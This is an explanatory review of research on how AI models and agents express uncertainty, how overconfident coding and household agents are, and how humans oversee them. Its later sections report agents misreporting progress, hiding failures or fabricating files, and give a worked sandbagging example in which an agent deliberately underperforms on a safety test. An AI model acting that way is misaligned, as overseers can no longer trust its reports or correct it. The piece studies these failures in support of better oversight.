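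The researchers deliberately asked about details that online text seldom mentions, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. Good answers from the AI therefore cannot explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". The design also means that the experiments cannot show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use. The researchers also tried three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

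Participants had little reason to expect such bad advice. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and without payments there is no penalty for guessing. Participants who believed the AI was usually right were therefore sensible to answer, although that belief was mistaken. The results fit both the simple explanation that people trust the AI too much and the researchers' suggestion that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough.

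None of the five experiments varied whether the AI expressed doubt, so it is unclear whether hedging would have restored "I don't know" answers. Hedges did reduce agreement in Kim and colleagues' study, but participants had to choose yes or no.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Developers may hesitate to let a model express doubt because people might stop trusting it. The broadest evidence comes from research on uncertainty communication in general, not on AI. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies individually found no effect. Many of the 28 had flaws, such as a comparison message that already contained some uncertainty, which would tend to hide any effect. But the seven studies without major flaws also showed no overall effect.

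People can lose trust in a claim without losing trust in whoever made it. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people. Adding a numeric range may have slightly lowered their trust in the number, but not in its source. In four earlier experiments, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), trust in the numbers fell by 0.15 standard deviations with a numeric range and by more when the uncertainty was stated in words. Warning an overseer that a claim is doubtful is meant to lower their trust in that claim to some extent.

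The way a model expresses doubt may matter. Kerr and colleagues also found that saying a figure is uncertain, without giving a number for the uncertainty, can reduce trust in both the figure and its source. "I'm not sure" gives no number either, so the reassuring results for numeric ranges may not apply to it. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting a lack of consensus slightly lowered it.

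It is unclear how far these findings apply to language models. Most of the studies that Dries and colleagues combined used fictitious communicators, and according to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), almost all measured trust right after people read a single message. Someone who uses a model every day sees its hedges hundreds of times and sometimes finds out whether they were justified.

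Kim and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence, and it shows a drawback to hedging. Hedges did not change how trustworthy people thought the AI was, but first-person hedges lowered their willingness to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 out of five. With impersonal hedges, willingness was 3.36. One participant complained that the AI was "very non-committal in its answers". The system hedged half of its answers whether or not they were right, so the result does not show what people would think of a model that seldom hedged and was usually wrong when it did.

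## AI agents that estimate whether they will succeed

An overseer who doubts a chatbot's answer can ignore it, but an AI agent may edit files, run programs and send messages for an hour before it reports back. Its overseer has to decide whether to delegate the task, whether to step in while the agent works, and whether to accept a report of success or check the work herself.

An accurate probability of success would help each time. Suppose a job would take her two hours, and checking the agent's work would take 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and she does the job herself whenever it fails, delegating saves her 120p − 20 minutes on average. That is worthwhile if p is above one in six. (The sum assumes that her check catches every failure and that a failed attempt does no damage, which is optimistic for an agent that can delete files.)

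### Confidence that grows with the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

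To test longer work, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs a reported fault in a real software project. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after every call they estimated their chance of succeeding. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

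The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Their estimates therefore distinguished successes from failures best in the early steps, and were worse at it in the later steps than at the start. An overseer who waited for an agent's confidence to fall before stepping in would have missed many of the failures.

### Sensible decisions from wrong estimates

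Barkan and colleagues also offered each model nine paid programming contracts, one after another, which it could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

The models' decisions were close to rational given their own estimates. For each level of winnings so far, the researchers looked for a cut-off in the estimated chance of success, such as 70%, above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. A model that has won nothing and is indifferent at 70% treats losing a dollar as about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as bad as gaining a dollar is good. All the models weighted losses more heavily than gains.

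Caution was not enough to make up for bad estimates. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80%, accepting the contract looks worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 60 cents. If the true chance is 40%, the contract is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −20 cents. The decision follows correctly from the estimate, so someone has to correct the estimate; telling the agent to weigh its options more carefully would not help.

Experience of failure only partly corrected the models' overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but it still predicted success too often and was no better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. All the models were instructed to treat past failures as evidence of overconfidence, so an agent without that instruction might learn less. The contracts also came from tasks that either all or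 none of the original models had solved, which should have made good and bad contracts easier to tell apart than in ordinary work.

### Reviewers that look for bugs

In these experiments the agent judged its own work, but Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a separate copy of the same model judge it. The agent worked on 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro, which needed changes to about four files on average. Before the work, the judge could read the project's code but not run it. During the work, it saw what the agent had done so far, and afterwards it saw the finished repair. In another version of the final review, the researchers told the judge to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

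| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Average estimate** | | | |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After the work, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
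| After the work, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Before starting work, Gemini put its chance of success at an average of 99%. An overseer who trusted these estimates would expect to save 99 minutes by delegating the two-hour job above, but at the true success rate of 22% she would save only about six minutes on average.

The judges tended to separate good repairs from bad ones slightly better before the agent started work than after it finished, although they had less information. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair raises the judge's confidence. In one case, the judge first estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent might lack the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy repair, but the repair failed.

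Confidence fell during the work, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence in their own work had risen. The two studies used different models and tasks, but part of the reason for the difference may be that a separate judge looking at half-finished work sees how much is missing. The falling confidence was not a useful warning, because it fell about as much when the agent was going to succeed. Claude's estimates dropped slightly more on successful repairs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), so an overseer who stepped in at the sharpest drops would have interrupted some repairs that were going to succeed.

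Telling reviewers to look for bugs made their estimates of success more realistic. Under ordinary review, 72% of failed repairs received an estimate of at least 70%, and the instruction cut this to 45%. In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a failed repair, a one-line addition that requested an extra piece of data. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would drop that data before anyone saw it, and gave 25%.

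The instruction to hunt for bugs lowered GPT's estimates equally for good and bad repairs. Rescaling the ordinary estimates against known results gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting, which also cost more than twice as much per review. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad repairs, which would help an overseer tell them from good ones, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

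Asking several models is not much of a safeguard either. Before starting, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and when they agreed, they were right only 13% of the time.

### Models from late 2026

The newest models in these coding studies date from around the end of 2025. The most recent evidence comes from *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 simulated household tasks such as finding bread, eating it and then lying down. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding.

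All eight models were overconfident overall. Late in a task, they also overestimated how much they had already completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. One model dropped its bread, saw that its hand was empty and reported that it had eaten the bread, which was still in view on the floor. Such mistakes also affected the models' forecasts of the final result. When a model wrongly reported progress and changed its forecast at the same time, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by an average of 31 percentage points.

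The models' confidence still helped distinguish successes from failures. Estimates made before the work had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87, well above the figures for coding. However, the tasks ranged from a single gesture to several linked errands, and failures are easier to predict when difficulty varies widely. Rescaling the confidence against known outcomes reduced every model's calibration error. The eight models included Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet but not its larger Opus, and the results may not carry over unchanged to programming.

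Smaller models seem to be worse at predicting whether they will succeed. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, by 38 and 41. This matters for organisations that have a cheap model try each job first and pass it to a stronger one when the cheap model predicts it will fail.

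*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI agents can tell when they need outside tools. For example, an agent should look up today's weather in Paris but not the capital of France. The researchers asked 18 models which tools a task required, then recorded which tools they used. On tasks that required none, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "none" 68% of the time but avoided using any only 33% of the time. It completed most of these tasks anyway, so the unnecessary calls mainly wasted time and money. Still, the description an agent gives an overseer of how it will work may not match what it does.

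### Training agents to predict failure

Developers can reward an agent for accurately forecasting its own success, much as they can reward a language model for accurate confidence in a single answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each task in a text-based household game six times. At every step, the model stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward used the Brier score to compare each step's confidence with the final result. Training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks.

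The agent mostly learned to predict which tasks it would fail. It could do this from the first step, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its trained confidence is therefore more useful for deciding whether to delegate a task than for deciding when to intervene.

Measuring the second ability takes care because an agent still working after 40 steps will probably fail, so a confidence score can look accurate just by falling as the attempt gets longer. In tests on recorded attempts, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success about as well as the trained confidence, or better, in two of three environments. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, instead predicted success from the numbers inside the model as it worked, and did better than methods based on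 its output. Both studies used small models from earlier generations, so they show that the methods can work but not how well they would work on a leading agent.

### What a time horizon means for one task

An overseer can also use outside measurements. The best known is the *time horizon* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled people on each of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time people take. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It measures task difficulty, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to finish the tasks it can do.

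In May 2026, METR warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure as they improve.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that every two-hour task is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on that last third. An overseer who knows only the length of her task should expect a 50% chance. If the agent then fails, the probability that the task is one it always fails is

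(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

The chance that a second attempt succeeds is therefore 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, it would still be 50%. After one failure, she should usually change the task or do it herself rather than run the agent again.

The figure also depends on which tasks METR chose. They are self-contained, have clear success criteria and need little background knowledge, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier work. The type of task can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as summarised in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models. An overseer at OpenAI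 would learn more from these separate rates, which form a simple competence map, than from any single time horizon.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's internal data with horizons estimated from benchmark scores and finds that the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long at an 80% success rate. The benchmark-based figure is an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but METR's warning about messy work gives reason to expect a large gap. The human task times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in them could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a two-hour horizon anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. The estimate of how long horizons take to double hardly changed in that analysis.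 Time horizons are therefore better evidence about how fast agents are improving than about whether to delegate a particular job.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also act on its uncertainty by stopping to ask a question, so the overseer does not have to interpret a number. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

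At most of these stops, Claude did not say that it might fail. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%) and ask for passwords or access (12%). An agent that asks which of two designs the user prefers may still be wrong about its ability to build either. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also sorted the reasons into categories itself. A better test would compare how often the work failed when the agent had asked and when it had not.

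Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The higher interruption rate supports that interpretation, but it doesn't show that users caught the errors that mattered.

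Having users approve every step may not have caught them either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot establish this. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. An overseer who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97% of requests, but so does one who rejects 30 at random, which would stop only about one of the harmful requests on average.

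### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make their overseers worse at overseeing them. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for approval. People get tired and approve without looking. They also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the skill to recognise mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators of highly automated systems have the least practice when they are most needed.

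Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers count each approval as a success, a tired overseer who accepts a smooth, confident summary in effect rewards the agent for writing more of them. Later versions of the agent would then be easier to approve and harder to check. This would add to the overconfidence that ordinary post-training already produces.

They offer this loop as a possibility and have not observed it in a deployed agent. Some of their evidence on declining skills is self-reported. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is hard to reconcile with a simple decline in attention, although those users may still be reading less of what the agent does.

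The paper addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. It also argues that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem because a tired person won't read them. Its remedies include grouping related actions into one review, having the overseer record her own view before she sees the agent's, scheduling regular work without AI, and moving people between tasks. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer finds them, which would distinguish the two overseers who both approve 97%. The paper acknowledges that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

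### When the agent has a reason to mislead

All of these estimates depend on the agent reporting honestly. In the long coding tasks, Barkan and colleagues told their models that only the accuracy of their estimates counted. But an agent whose training rewards accepted work has an incentive to report high confidence whatever its real chances. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents hid failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones, or fabricating files. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that an agent can also reach the right output for the wrong reasons, so overseers need to review how it worked as well as what it produced.

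Training agents to predict their own failures makes honest agents easier to oversee, but it would also help an agent that meant to deceive. Suppose an agent wants to answer exactly 50 of 100 questions correctly on a safety test, to appear less capable than it is. It expects to solve 80 of them but can solve only 60 of those. If it tries 50 of the 80 and fails the rest on purpose, it will get about 38 right. Barkan and colleagues think evaluators could probably detect such a shortfall in the models they tested. An agent with accurate estimates would hit its target and be harder to catch.

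An overseer can test an agent's honesty without relying on its stated confidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summary with the log of its actions, and occasionally assigning an impossible task, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file. An honest agent should report that the file is missing.
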